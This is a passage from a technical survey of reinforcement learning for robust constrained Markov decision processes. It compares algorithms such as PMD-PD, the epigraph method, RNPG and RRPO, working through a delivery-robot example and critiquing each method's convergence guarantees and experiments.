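The function $\ell_y$ is the tangent line or plane to $h$ at $y$. Since $h$ is convex, it never falls below $\ell_y$, so $B$ is never negative, and $B$ is zero when $x=y$. Choosing $h(x)=\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$ gives half the squared Euclidean distance. Choosing $h(x)=\sum_i x_i\log x_i$ gives the KL divergence $\sum_i x_i\log(x_i/y_i)$ when $x$ and $y$ are probability distributions.

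KL divergence is more sensitive than Euclidean distance to changes in the probability of rare actions. With two actions, lowering a probability from 0.5 to 0.491 and lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 are equally large moves in Euclidean distance. In KL divergence, the second move is about 40 times as large because it makes a rare action ten times rarer.

With the KL divergence, the minimisation has a simple solution. The probabilities must sum to 1, so add a term $\nu\sum_a\pi(a)$ and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero:

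$$Q_t(s,a)+\frac1\eta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}+1\Big)+\nu=0,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{-\eta Q_t(s,a)}}{Z_t(s)},$$

where $Z_t(s)$ rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The step multiplies each action's probability by $e^{-\eta Q}$, so only the differences between costs-to-go matter.

Suppose the robot drives fast half the time, the multiplier is 2 and the step size is 5. At this multiplier the adversary chooses "hit", so the cost is $0.1+2\times0.2=0.5$ for driving fast and 0.4 for driving slowly. The odds of driving fast fall from 1 to $e^{-0.5}=0.607$, which gives $x=0.378$. A Euclidean step of the same size would take $x$ to 0.25, and a second would take it to zero. A KL step never takes a positive probability to zero, so the robot keeps trying both actions. The KL step also cannot raise a probability that is already zero, which is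 why these algorithms usually start from a uniform policy.

As the step size grows, the update comes closer to putting all probability on the lowest-cost action. An exact step of any size cannot raise the weighted cost while the kernel and multipliers stay fixed, for the same reason that an exact step by the adversary cannot lower it.

### The natural policy gradient

Many programs store a policy as a table of unrestricted numbers $\theta_{s,a}$ and convert them to probabilities with the softmax formula:

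$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\theta_{s,a}}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\theta_{s,a'}}}.$$

Multiplying a probability by $e^{-\eta Q}$ is then the same as subtracting $\eta Q$ from its $\theta$. The ordinary gradient gives a different step, because

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)$$

is tiny for rare actions and rarely visited states. If the robot drives fast on only 1% of runs, an ordinary gradient step changes its log-odds 25 times more slowly than at $x=0.5$, even when driving fast has become the better choice.

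The natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a change in $\theta$ alters the action probabilities. This removes the factors $d(s)$ and $\pi(a\mid s)$ and leaves a step proportional to $Q$, apart from a constant in each state that the softmax formula cancels. The natural policy gradient for softmax policies is therefore the KL mirror descent step, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence*. Results about either method carry over to the other.

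### Why the iterates circle

After each policy step, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier by the amount of the violation. In the robot's first round, worst-case hits are $0.2\times0.378=0.0755$, which is 0.0445 under the limit. With a multiplier step of 1, the multiplier falls from 2 to about 1.956.

To see what happens next, suppose for now that the kernel stays at "hit", so that the problem is an ordinary CMDP. Each round then performs two updates:

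$$\frac{x}{1-x}\leftarrow\frac{x}{1-x}\,e^{1.5-\lambda},\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+0.2x-0.12\}.$$

The solution is $x=0.6$ and $\lambda=1.5$, where neither update changes anything. The iterates do not settle there from the starting point above. The next two rounds lower $x$ to 0.278 and then 0.206, and the multiplier to 1.891 and then 1.812. After six or seven rounds the multiplier is down to about 1.5, but $x$ has fallen to about 0.11. Hits are then far below the limit, so the multiplier keeps falling. By the time $x$ is back at 0.6, the multiplier is below 1, and $x$ overshoots to 0.96. After 34 rounds the pair is almost back where it started, at $x=0.488$ and $\lambda=1.997$.

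Smaller steps would not fix this. In a plot with the log-odds of driving fast on the horizontal axis and the multiplier on the vertical axis, the policy update moves points horizontally and the multiplier update moves them vertically. Both updates preserve area, so the iterates cannot spiral in towards the solution. If the algorithm computed both updates from the old values, the iterates would spiral outwards.

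The circling doesn't show in the averages over those 34 rounds, because $x$ averages 0.60 and the hit rate averages 0.12, exactly the correct values. In single rounds, though, the hit rate ranges from 0.02 to 0.19, so a designer who stops training at an arbitrary round could get almost any of the policies in the cycle.

### PMD-PD

Liu and colleagues' algorithm for ordinary CMDPs, policy mirror descent-primal dual (PMD-PD), changes both updates. The policy update uses an augmented multiplier,

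$$\tilde\lambda_{k,j}=\lambda_{k,j}+\eta_\lambda\big(V^j_{\pi_k}-b_j\big),$$

where $\eta_\lambda$ is the multiplier's step size. The plain multiplier is a running total of past violations and has already counted the latest one. Adding it again gives a forecast of the next multiplier, so the policy starts to turn back earlier.

The next table compares the two versions for the robot, with the kernel still fixed at "hit".

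| Round | $x$, plain | $\lambda$, plain | $x$, augmented | $\lambda$, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 0.500 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 1.956 | 0.382 | 1.956 |
| 3 | 0.206 | 1.812 | 0.227 | 1.820 |
| 7 | 0.114 | 1.437 | 0.160 | 1.473 |
| 13 | 0.412 | 0.991 | 0.503 | 1.126 |
| 24 | 0.964 | 1.550 | 0.872 | 1.597 |
| 34 | 0.488 | 1.997 | 0.385 | 1.670 |

With the augmented multiplier, the loop shrinks. Near the solution, each loop takes about 28 rounds and halves the distance to the solution. This is slow because the policy step size of 5 is small for this problem. With a step size of 50, the distance would shrink by 28% every round.

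PMD-PD also changes how it updates the multiplier itself:

$$\lambda_{k+1,j}=\max\Big\{-\eta_\lambda\big(V^j_{\pi_{k+1}}-b_j\big),\ \lambda_{k,j}+\eta_\lambda\big(V^j_{\pi_{k+1}}-b_j\big)\Big\}.$$

The usual rule replaces a negative multiplier with zero. This rule stops the multiplier where the augmented multiplier reaches zero, so the policy update never rewards the robot for hitting things. The stored multiplier of an inactive constraint therefore stays positive. For example, if the limit on hits were 0.25, the robot would always drive fast, with hits 0.05 below the limit, and the stored multiplier would settle at 0.05. The constraint would have no effect on the policy, and the augmented multiplier would correctly be zero. The augmented multiplier is thus the better measure of how strongly a constraint affects the policy.

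The usual rule also caps the multiplier at $2/\big((1-\gamma)\xi\big)$, where $\xi$ is the margin in Slater's condition. PMD-PD has no cap, so the designer doesn't need to know $\xi$.

### Staying close to the previous policy

Within each round $k$, PMD-PD holds the multipliers fixed and approximately solves a regularised MDP:

$$\min_\pi\Big\{\tilde V_k(\pi)+\alpha\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big\}.$$

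$\tilde V_k$ is the value of the cost weighted by the augmented multipliers, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull towards the previous policy. The algorithm solves this by repeated natural policy gradient steps. With the step size used in the theorem, each one is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{-q(s,a)/\alpha},$$

where $q$ is the regularised cost-to-go without the penalty on the current action. Every inner step therefore starts again from $\pi_k$, with $q$ brought up to date. The robot makes only one decision, so $q$ doesn't change and one inner step is enough. Its step size of 5 corresponds to $\alpha=0.2$.

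Many algorithms pull the policy towards the uniform distribution instead, to keep it exploring, but this biases the final policy. Suppose again that the limit on hits is 0.25, so the robot should always drive fast. Driving fast has a cost of 0.1 and driving slowly a cost of 0.4. With a pull of strength 0.2 towards the uniform policy, $x$ would converge to 0.82. A pull of the same strength towards the previous policy multiplies the odds by $e^{1.5}=4.5$ in every round, so $x$ approaches 1. The pull towards the previous policy limits the change in each round but vanishes as the policy settles.

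Bossens and Nitanda misprint the divergence in this penalty as one logarithm divided by another. It should be the logarithm of the ratio, as above. The printed version would give each state a penalty of 1 instead of 0 when the two policies are identical.

### Convergence rates

Earlier primal-dual methods had guarantees of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ policy updates, and Liu and colleagues explain why this rate looked like a barrier. The lowest score that any policy can reach depends on the multiplier $\lambda$. For the robot facing "hit", it is $0.1+0.08\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 1.5 and $0.4-0.12\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is above it. The slope jumps from 0.08 to −0.12 at the peak without shrinking first, so its size does not indicate how close the peak is. In general, methods that climb such functions by following the slope can do no better than $1/\sqrt T$.

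PMD-PD gets round this because its policy is not the best reply to the current multiplier, and so cannot jump. Using the last violation as a forecast of the next one introduces an error of at most

$$\frac{\eta_\lambda}{2}\sum_j\big(V^j_{\pi_{k+1}}-V^j_{\pi_k}\big)^2$$

in each round. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the KL penalty for moving from $\pi_k$ to $\pi_{k+1}$ covers this error. Most of the other terms cancel from one round to the next, so the total error stays bounded and the average over $K$ rounds falls as $1/K$. Each round needs a number of inner steps that grows with $\log K$, and the rate per policy update is therefore $\mathcal{O}(\log T/T)$, for both the cost and the violation.

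The theorem's constants are large. It sets $\alpha=2\gamma^2m\eta_\lambda/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is nearly 2 million for $\gamma=0.99$, one constraint and $\eta_\lambda=1$. One step then changes the odds between two actions by only 0.005%, even if their costs-to-go differ by 100. With two actions per state, the bound on the average excess cost is about $1.4\times10^8/K$. Because costs lie between −1 and 1, the excess cannot exceed 200, so the bound is uninformative for the first 680,000 rounds.

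The factor $\gamma^2$ is also a mistake, though usually a harmless one. In a problem with a single decision, such as the robot's, $\gamma=0$, so the formula would allow $\alpha=0$. The factor comes from a lemma which implies that changing the policy has no effect on the visited state-action pairs when $\gamma=0$. This is false because the first action changes. Removing $\gamma^2$ corrects the formula. The published value is still large enough when $\gamma$ is above about 0.71, because the formula contains a spare factor of 2.

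In their main experiment, on a random CMDP with 20 states, 10 actions, one constraint and $\gamma=0.8$, Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 1, although the theorem prescribes 0.00125. They took a single inner step per round, so $\alpha$ drops out of the update, which becomes the plain KL step with augmented multipliers. The excess cost still fell at close to $1/T$, compared with about $1/\sqrt T$ for the two older methods they tested. This suggests that the augmented multiplier is mainly responsible for the faster convergence in practice, but the evidence comes from only one small problem.

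Both the theorem and these measurements concern averages over rounds, so a safe round can offset an unsafe one. A variant, PMD-PD-Zero, tightens each limit by an amount proportional to $1/K$, which removes the average violation once $K$ is large enough. It requires knowing $\xi$, and individual rounds may still break the limit.

The published algorithm returns the average of the action probabilities, $\frac1K\sum_k\pi_k$. This average has the guaranteed value for the robot, but not in general, because values are linear in the occupancy measure and not in the action probabilities. The designer can instead draw one of the $K$ policies at the start of each episode, or weight each $\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)$ in the average by how often $\pi_k$ visits $s$. The weighted average works only for a single known kernel, because the weights depend on the kernel.

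Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, guarantee that the last policy converges instead. They subtract $\frac{\omega}{2}\lVert\lambda\rVert^2$ from the Lagrangian, which damps the multipliers and stops the circling, but biases the solution. For the robot facing "hit", a mixed policy requires a multiplier of 1.5, and with the penalty the multiplier can settle there only if the hit rate exceeds the limit by $1.5\,\omega$. With $\omega=0.01$, the robot ends at $x=0.675$ and a hit rate of 0.135. The designer can offset the bias by lowering the limit, or reduce it with a smaller $\omega$, though this weakens the damping. The guarantee also assumes gradient domination, a condition that rules out policies where the gradient is nearly zero but the cost is still far from its minimum.

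### The cost of sampling

When the algorithm has to estimate values from simulated runs, reaching an average error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ rounds, with about $1/\epsilon^2$ runs for each estimate. This requires $\tilde{\mathcal{O}}(\epsilon^{-3})$ samples in total, so the error falls as $T^{-1/3}$, where $T$ now counts samples. The comparable earlier method needed $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples, a rate of $T^{-1/4}$. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 1,000 times as many samples instead of 10,000 times as many.

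Better rates are possible. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier method that needs only $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples, though it has to estimate the transition probabilities. In *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, Xu, Ganesh and colleagues reach about $T^{-1/2}$ without estimating them, for problems that limit the long-run average cost instead of the discounted sum. That rate holds when the algorithm is given the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes until the starting state has little effect on the current one.

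### The robust algorithm, step by step

Robust Sample-based PMD-PD, from Bossens and Nitanda, adds an adversary to this scheme. It starts with the uniform policy, the nominal kernel $p_0$ and the multipliers $\lambda_{0,j}=\max\{0,-\eta_\lambda(\hat V^j_{\pi_0,p_0}-b_j)\}$, where the hat marks an estimate. Round $k$ then has four steps:

1. Estimate the costs-to-go. For every state and action, run the simulator under the current policy and the kernel $p_k$, and average the discounted costs. The costs use the augmented multipliers and include the penalty for moving away from $\pi_k$.
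2. Update the policy by the multiplicative step. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a set number of times with the kernel and multipliers unchanged, and call the result $\pi_{k+1}$.
3. Update the kernel. Hold $\pi_{k+1}$ fixed and run approximate transition mirror ascent to get $p_{k+1}$, the (nearly) worst kernel for the weighted cost.
4. Update the multipliers. Run $\pi_{k+1}$ under $p_{k+1}$ from the normal starting distribution, estimate each constraint cost and apply the PMD-PD rule.

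The order matters because the multiplier update must use the new policy's constraint costs under its new worst-case kernel. Measuring those costs under the old kernel could miss constraint violations that the policy change made possible.

In the pseudocode, the policy update in step 2 uses the augmented multipliers, but the adversary's update in step 3 uses the plain ones. The two updates therefore weight the constraints slightly differently until the violations disappear. Near a multiplier where the adversary switches kernels, this difference can change which kernel it picks.

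Step 4 is sensitive to noise. In the robot's first round, the true violation is −0.0445. With 100 simulated runs, the standard error of the hit rate is 0.026, more than half the magnitude of the violation. Since the multiplier adds up these estimates, their errors accumulate.

### When the kernel can change

With the kernel free to change, the robot's circling becomes dangerous because the adversary chooses "hit" only while the multiplier is above 1. In the table, the plain multiplier drops to 0.991 in round 13, and the adversary switches to "late" in the next round. The multiplier then falls to zero, just as it does when it starts below 1, and the robot ends up always driving fast. From the same start, the augmented multiplier never falls below 1.126, so the adversary stays with "hit" and the policy converges to $x=0.6$.

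The augmented multiplier doesn't keep the robot safe from every starting point. Under the algorithm's own starting rule, the uniform policy has a nominal hit rate of 0.05, which is 0.07 below the limit, so the first multiplier is 0.07. The adversary chooses "late" from the first round, the multiplier never exceeds 0.12, and the robot learns to drive fast all the time. A convergence theorem for the algorithm must therefore exclude problems like this one or guarantee something weaker than safety under every kernel.

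Starting the multiplier much higher can also fail. If it starts at 3, the probability of driving fast falls to about one in ten thousand before the multiplier gets down to 1.5. Multiplicative steps cannot raise that probability quickly, and the multiplier drops below 1 while the robot is still driving slowly on nearly every run. Fully optimising the policy in each round would avoid the delay but bring back the jumps.

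When the multiplier starts high, a simple remedy is to keep every action's probability above a small floor and update the multiplier more slowly. With a floor of 0.01 and a multiplier step of 0.1, the robot's multiplier would fall no lower than about 1.2, even if it started at 50. These settings depend on the problem, and in a larger problem the designer won't know in advance at which multiplier the adversary switches. To check whether any run had failed in this way, the designer could train from several starting multipliers and compute each final policy's worst-case constraint costs separately.

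## Algorithms that do without strong duality

Lagrangian methods use multipliers to combine the cost and the constraint costs into one sum, and when there is a duality gap, the best multiplier may not lead to the right policy. Several algorithms avoid this by treating the costs separately. At each step they evaluate each cost under its own worst-case kernel, then pick one and update the policy to improve only that cost.

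Kitamura and colleagues give another reason for not adding, which they call gradient conflict. Suppose that changing an action lowers the cost under one kernel and raises the weighted constraint cost by the same amount under another. The two gradients cancel and gradient descent stops, even if a very different policy would score better. For any discount factor $\gamma$, they construct a problem with only two kernels in which gradient descent stops at a score at least $3\gamma/\big(16(1-\gamma)\big)$ above the minimum, which is about 1.7 for $\gamma=0.9$.

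### The epigraph method

The epigraph method turns the cost into one more constraint. It sets a threshold $b_0$ for the cost and looks for the policy with the smallest value of

$$\Delta_{b_0}(\pi)=\max\Big\{\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}V^0_{\pi,p}-b_0,\ \ \max_j\Big(\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}V^j_{\pi,p}-b_j\Big)\Big\},$$

the largest violation. If that value is zero or less, some policy meets the threshold and every limit, so the threshold can come down. If it is positive, the threshold must go up. The lowest threshold that some safe policy can meet is the true optimum, whether or not there is a duality gap. The algorithm finds it by bisection, halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

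For the delivery robot, $\Delta_{b_0}=\max\{0.4-0.2x-b_0,\ 0.2x-0.12\}$. Starting from the range 0 to 1, the search goes as follows.

| Threshold for lateness | Best $x$ | Largest violation | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.050 | −0.110 | Lower |
| 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.015 | Raise |
| 0.375 | 0.363 | −0.048 | Lower |
| 0.3125 | 0.519 | −0.016 | Lower |
| 0.28125 | 0.597 | −0.001 | Lower |

If the search stops here, it returns $x=0.597$, with worst-case lateness of 0.281 and hits of 0.119.

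For each threshold, an inner loop searches for the best $x$ by gradient steps, each using the gradient of the largest violation only. With a threshold of 0.25 and $x=0.5$, lateness is 0.05 too high and hits are 0.02 under the limit, so the algorithm steps to reduce lateness. A Euclidean step of size 1 takes $x$ to 0.6, and another takes it to 0.7. Hits are now the larger violation, so the next step takes $x$ back to 0.6. The loop returns the best policy it visited, here $x=0.7$ with a violation of 0.02. Smaller steps would get closer to the minimum of 0.015.

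The outer search is sound. Kitamura and colleagues prove that if each inner loop comes within $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the smallest possible violation, and each evaluation is accurate to $\epsilon_{\text{est}}$, then $K$ rounds of bisection give a policy whose cost and violations are too high by at most

$$2(\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+\epsilon_{\text{est}})+\frac{2^{-K}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound for bisection allows for errors in the estimates, so Ganguly and colleagues go too far when they object that bisection works only with perfect estimates. If an error of just over 0.015 made the robot's search accept the threshold of 0.25, the search would end at $x=0.675$, with hits 0.015 over the limit. A large error does more damage because the search never goes back to a range it has discarded.

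Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed that the inner loop always finds the smallest violation, which gave a total of about $\epsilon^{-4}$ robust evaluations, but their erratum withdraws this claim. When two violations tie, the proof shows that each gradient on its own leads to an improvement, but gradient descent may follow any average of the two. That average can be zero, as it is for slopes of −1 and 1. Gradient descent can therefore get stuck when minimising a maximum, just as it can when minimising a sum.

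Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues recover the $\epsilon^{-4}$ rate under two extra conditions. The process must be able to start in every state, and for every policy, either only one kernel is worst or one of the models tied for worst gives the highest cost-to-go for every state and action. An RCMDP can easily fail both alternatives in the second condition, because at the solution the cost and a constraint usually tie and have different worst kernels. The robot fails both too, but gradient descent still works for it because $\Delta_{b_0}$ is convex when there is a single decision. Even when the conditions hold, the bound on the number of iterations contains a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ at $\gamma=0.9$.

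A trapped inner loop mostly hurts performance. It overstates the smallest possible violation, so the search returns a threshold that is too high or finds no safe policy. It does not make an unsafe policy look safe, because the algorithm checks each constraint under the kernel that is worst for that constraint.

Kitamura and colleagues tested the epigraph method on randomly generated problems with five constraints and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The uncertainty set was a list of five kernels, a KL set or a single kernel. In all three settings the method quickly found a safe policy with a low cost, and with a single kernel it came close to the optimum computed by linear programming. A method based on multipliers failed to find a safe policy with the KL set, and averaging its policies failed with the list of five kernels. These results are encouraging, but random problems may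 seldom contain the traps that invalidate the theorem.

### Why every guarantee needs extra assumptions

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that RCMDPs are NP-hard by a reduction from 3-SAT, and their proof shows what to look for in the other methods' theorems. 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause gives values for three variables and is satisfied if at least one variable has its given value. In their RCMDP, the policy chooses "true" or "false" in a separate state for each variable. Each clause becomes a constraint, and the worst kernel for that constraint sends the agent to the states that test the clause. A policy meets all the limits only if its choices satisfy every clause. Otherwise, with $\gamma=0.9$, it breaks some limit by at least 0.37.

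Slater's condition doesn't remove the difficulty. Raising every limit by half of that 0.37 gives all solvable instances a margin of 0.18 and leaves unsolvable ones infeasible. If an algorithm needed only Slater's condition to find a single, nearly safe policy in polynomial time, running it and checking the result would solve 3-SAT efficiently, which no known algorithm does. A theorem that guarantees such a policy in polynomial time must therefore assume more than Slater's condition. The proof uses as many constraints as there are clauses, so it doesn't rule out an efficient method for problems with one or two constraints.

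### Robust natural policy gradient

Robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), from Ganguly and colleagues, drops the search over thresholds. It minimises

$$\max\Big\{\frac1\lambda\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}V^0_{\pi,p},\ \ \max_j\Big(\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}V^j_{\pi,p}-b_j+\xi\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ is a large constant that never changes, unlike a multiplier, and $\xi$ is a safety margin. All costs must be at least zero. When every limit holds with the margin to spare, the scaled cost is the larger term and the algorithm lowers it. When a policy clearly breaks a limit, dividing by $\lambda$ makes the cost term small, and the algorithm works on the constraint. Each update is the KL mirror descent step, applied to whichever quantity is larger.

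If the robot starts at $x=0.5$, with $\lambda=50$ and no margin, the scaled lateness is $0.3/50=0.006$ and hits are 0.02 under the limit, so the algorithm reduces lateness. The costs-to-go are also divided by 50, so a step of size 5 raises the odds of driving fast by only 2%, and $x$ becomes 0.505. After 27 such steps, $x$ reaches 0.632 and hits become the larger term. Hits are not scaled down, so the next step cuts the odds by 63% and $x$ falls to 0.387, from which it takes 50 more steps to recover.

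The algorithm returns the best single policy it has visited, which avoids averaging or mixing policies. For the robot, that policy is at about $x=0.627$, with hits of 0.125, slightly over the limit. The excess at the exact minimum is $0.28/(\lambda+1)$, which shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero. A margin $\xi$ removes this excess. With $\xi=0.02$ and the theorem's choice of $\lambda=2/\big((1-\gamma)\xi\big)=100$, the minimum is at $x=0.515$, with hits of 0.103 and lateness of 0.297.

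Ganguly and colleagues assume that the optimal policy meets every constraint with a margin of $\xi$. They prove that, when $\xi$ is known, a number of iterations proportional to $\epsilon^{-2}\xi^{-2}$ gives a policy that meets every constraint and has a cost at most $\epsilon$ above the optimum. Their assumption is much stronger than Slater's condition, which only requires that some policy have such a margin. The robot example violates the assumption because its optimal policy reaches the limit on hits.

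This assumption often makes the constraints irrelevant to the optimal cost. If the optimal policy satisfies every constraint strictly, small enough changes to it cannot violate one, so it is at least a local optimum of the cost alone. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues show that for (s,a)-rectangular sets, when the process can start in any state, every local optimum of the cost is a global one. The best policy that satisfies the constraints then costs no more than the best policy without them.

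The result is more useful when read as a comparison with any policy that satisfies the constraint with margin $\xi$, and the proof supports this reading. For the robot with $\xi=0.02$, the best such policy is $x=0.5$, with lateness 0.30. The designer accepts 0.02 more lateness in exchange for strict safety.

When the margin is unknown, the theorem uses $\xi=0$ and $\lambda=2/\big((1-\gamma)\epsilon\big)$. It then requires about $\epsilon^{-4}$ iterations and allows violations of up to $\epsilon$.

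Both versions need two more assumptions. For some $\beta<1$, every kernel in the set must satisfy

$$\gamma\,p(s'\mid s,a)\le\beta\,p_0(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $p_0$ is the nominal model. Ganguly and colleagues describe this as requiring that the nominal model allow every outcome the adversary can produce, but it requires far more than that. The adversary can never raise a probability by a factor of $1/\gamma$ or more, which limits any increase to about 1% for $\gamma=0.99$ and 11% for $\gamma=0.9$. In the example with corridors, queues and crowds, the adversary doubles the probability of moving from a queue to a crowd, so the theorem doesn't apply. It also excludes large 3-SAT instances, where the adversary can send the agent to any clause with certainty.

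The other assumption is that one policy minimises the objective from every starting state. This is natural in an RMDP without constraints, but in constrained problems the right mixture of actions often depends on the starting state.

The dependence on the discount factor is also unclear. The published theorem for a known margin contains $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, but substituting its value of $\lambda$ into the lemma used to prove it gives $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$. For $\gamma=0.99$ these factors differ by $10^8$. Both bounds also contain $(1-\beta)^{-2}$. Since the set includes the nominal model, $\beta$ must be at least $\gamma$, so this factor adds at least two more powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

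In their experiments, Ganguly and colleagues used $\lambda=50$ throughout and did not assume a known margin. One task was a river with six islands, where swimming downstream becomes more dangerous. Only RNPG stayed within the limit there. The epigraph method exceeded it, and a version of RNPG with Euclidean steps sometimes did too. On a random problem with 15 states and 20 actions, RNPG found a safe policy with a higher reward than either of the other two methods. The two versions of RNPG differ only in the distance measure, so comparing them gives useful evidence for KL steps.

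The next table gives average running times in seconds. The epigraph method tried 10 thresholds with 100 inner steps each.

| Task | RNPG | Epigraph, $\gamma=0.9$ | Epigraph, $\gamma=0.99$ | Epigraph, $\gamma=0.995$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 49 | 191 | 229 | 290 |
| Random problem | 78 | 290 | 316 | 453 |
| Frozen lake | 160 | 454 | 561 | 620 |
| Garbage collector | 177 | 345 | 400 | 490 |

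RNPG was between 1.9 and 6 times as fast. Avoiding the outer search does save time, but these figures don't show how running time grows with $\gamma$ for both methods. The ratio depends on how many steps each method took, and the table gives only one time for RNPG and doesn't state the discount factor used.

### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), from Ma and colleagues, doesn't compare the cost with the constraints at all. It keeps a record of the best safe policy so far and uses a tolerance $\delta$. In terms of costs, each round does one of three things:

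1. If some worst-case constraint cost is more than $\delta$ over its limit, take a natural policy gradient step that lowers it.
2. If every limit holds to within $\delta$, and the worst-case cost is no more than $\delta$ above the recorded one, record the policy and its cost.
3. If every limit holds to within $\delta$ but the cost is higher than that, take a step that lowers the cost.

The published pseudocode for RRPO records a policy without changing it. With exact values, the same policy would pass again in every later round and the algorithm would stop making progress. An implementation should therefore also take a cost-lowering step when it records a policy, as in CRPO, the earlier algorithm for ordinary CMDPs that RRPO adapts.

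With this change, a tolerance of 0.01 and a step size of 1, the robot starts at $x=0.5$, where hits are 0.10. The algorithm records the policy and lowers lateness, which takes $x$ to 0.550, then 0.599, then 0.646. Hits are now 0.129, which is within the tolerance, so the algorithm records this policy too. The next step takes $x$ to 0.690 and hits to 0.138, which triggers a repair step that returns $x$ to 0.646. The final policy has a lateness of 0.271 but exceeds the limit on hits by 0.009. To stay within 0.12, the designer can run the algorithm with a limit of 0.11.

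Ma and colleagues prove that after $T$ iterations, both the excess cost and the permitted violation are of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the largest total variation distance between two kernels in the uncertainty set for any one state and action. The theorem assumes that every policy, under its worst kernel, visits every state with some minimum probability. Starting from random states guarantees this. Estimating the values takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples per iteration, so reducing the error to $\epsilon$, apart from the term in $c$, takes about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples in total.

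More training never removes the term in $c$. An earlier version of the theorem left it out, and Ma and colleagues added it after reviewers' comments revealed an error in the proof. The term comes from a difference between the states a policy visits under two different worst kernels. A standard bound on that difference allows the correction in the proof to be as large as $2\gamma c/(1-\gamma)^3$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and costs between 0 and 1, this exceeds the full range of possible values once $c$ is above about 0.00005. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm trained only on the nominal model should have the same kind of bound, so the theorem doesn't show that robust training helps.

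In practice, RRPO can violate the constraints by less than its theorem allows. A designer can set a small $\delta$, and if the evaluations are accurate, the worst-case constraint costs of any policy the algorithm records exceed their limits by at most $\delta$. The term in $c$ affects whether the algorithm is guaranteed to find such a policy.

Ma and colleagues tested RRPO against CRPO on a four-by-six grid with a discount factor of 0.99. Each obstacle the agent hit and each attempt to leave the grid counted as 1, and the agent had to keep the expected total below 0.2. Moves always succeeded in training but could slip in testing. CRPO learned the shortest path, while RRPO learned a longer one that stayed safe when moves slipped. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, each step above a set speed added to the total limited by the constraint. With gravity raised from 0.0025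 to 0.003, RRPO's total was much lower than CRPO's.

These tests compare a robust algorithm with a non-robust one, so they give little evidence about whether avoiding multipliers helps. A test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a limit on energy use, is more relevant because all the methods were robust. Robust policy gradient without constraints scored highest but broke the limit. Among policies within the limit, RRPO did better than a robust method with multipliers. In another comparison, a robust version of CRPO, which picks its final policy at random from those it has visited, gave much more variable returns than RRPO, which keeps the best.

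### How many samples the problem needs

Counting samples is harder than counting iterations because the best policy for an RCMDP may need memory. Ganguly and Ghosh deal with this by adding the remaining budget to the state. In their version, the agent must collect at least $b$ units of some quantity, such as completed safety checks, in an episode of $H$ steps. The budget starts at $b$ and falls by whatever the agent collects:

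$$c_1=b,\qquad c_{h+1}=c_h-g_h(s_h,a_h).$$

The expected final budget must be zero or less in the worst case. A policy that depends on the current state and budget can then react to what has already happened.

The adversary can react too, so Ganguly and Ghosh let it choose separately for each budget level. This keeps the set rectangular and makes dynamic programming possible. Their algorithm, robust constrained value iteration (RCVI), works backwards from the last step and solves a small linear program with one constraint at each combination of state and budget. It needs

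$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\frac{SAH^5}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

samples, drawn from the nominal model at states and actions of the algorithm's choice. The number of budget levels doesn't appear because the budget changes in a known way, and only the original transitions need estimating. More levels do mean more linear programs. With 15 states, 20 actions, 100 steps and $\epsilon=1$, the formula gives $3\times10^{12}$ samples before constants and logarithms.

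The resulting policy misses the requirement by at most $\epsilon$. Its reward is guaranteed to be at most $\epsilon$ below that of any policy that meets the requirement on every trajectory the adversary can produce, not just on average. Ganguly and Ghosh chose this restricted comparison because the true optimum is hard to compute. For the delivery robot, a similar rule would forbid hits altogether, since even one hit exceeds a limit of 0.12. The comparison policy would always drive slowly and have a lateness of 0.40, although the true optimum is 0.28. RCVI may find a better policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

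A lower bound for RMDPs also applies to RCMDPs, since an RMDP is an RCMDP without constraints. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) proves that some problems with $\ell_1$ or chi-squared sets require at least about

$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

samples when the radius is at most $1-\gamma$. This is the same as for an ordinary MDP. No algorithm can therefore improve on the $\epsilon^{-2}$ in RCVI's bound. The powers of $H$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ are harder to compare because one result concerns episodes of fixed length and the other discounted costs. A lower bound specific to RCMDPs, which would show how many extra samples the constraints require, still seems to be missing.

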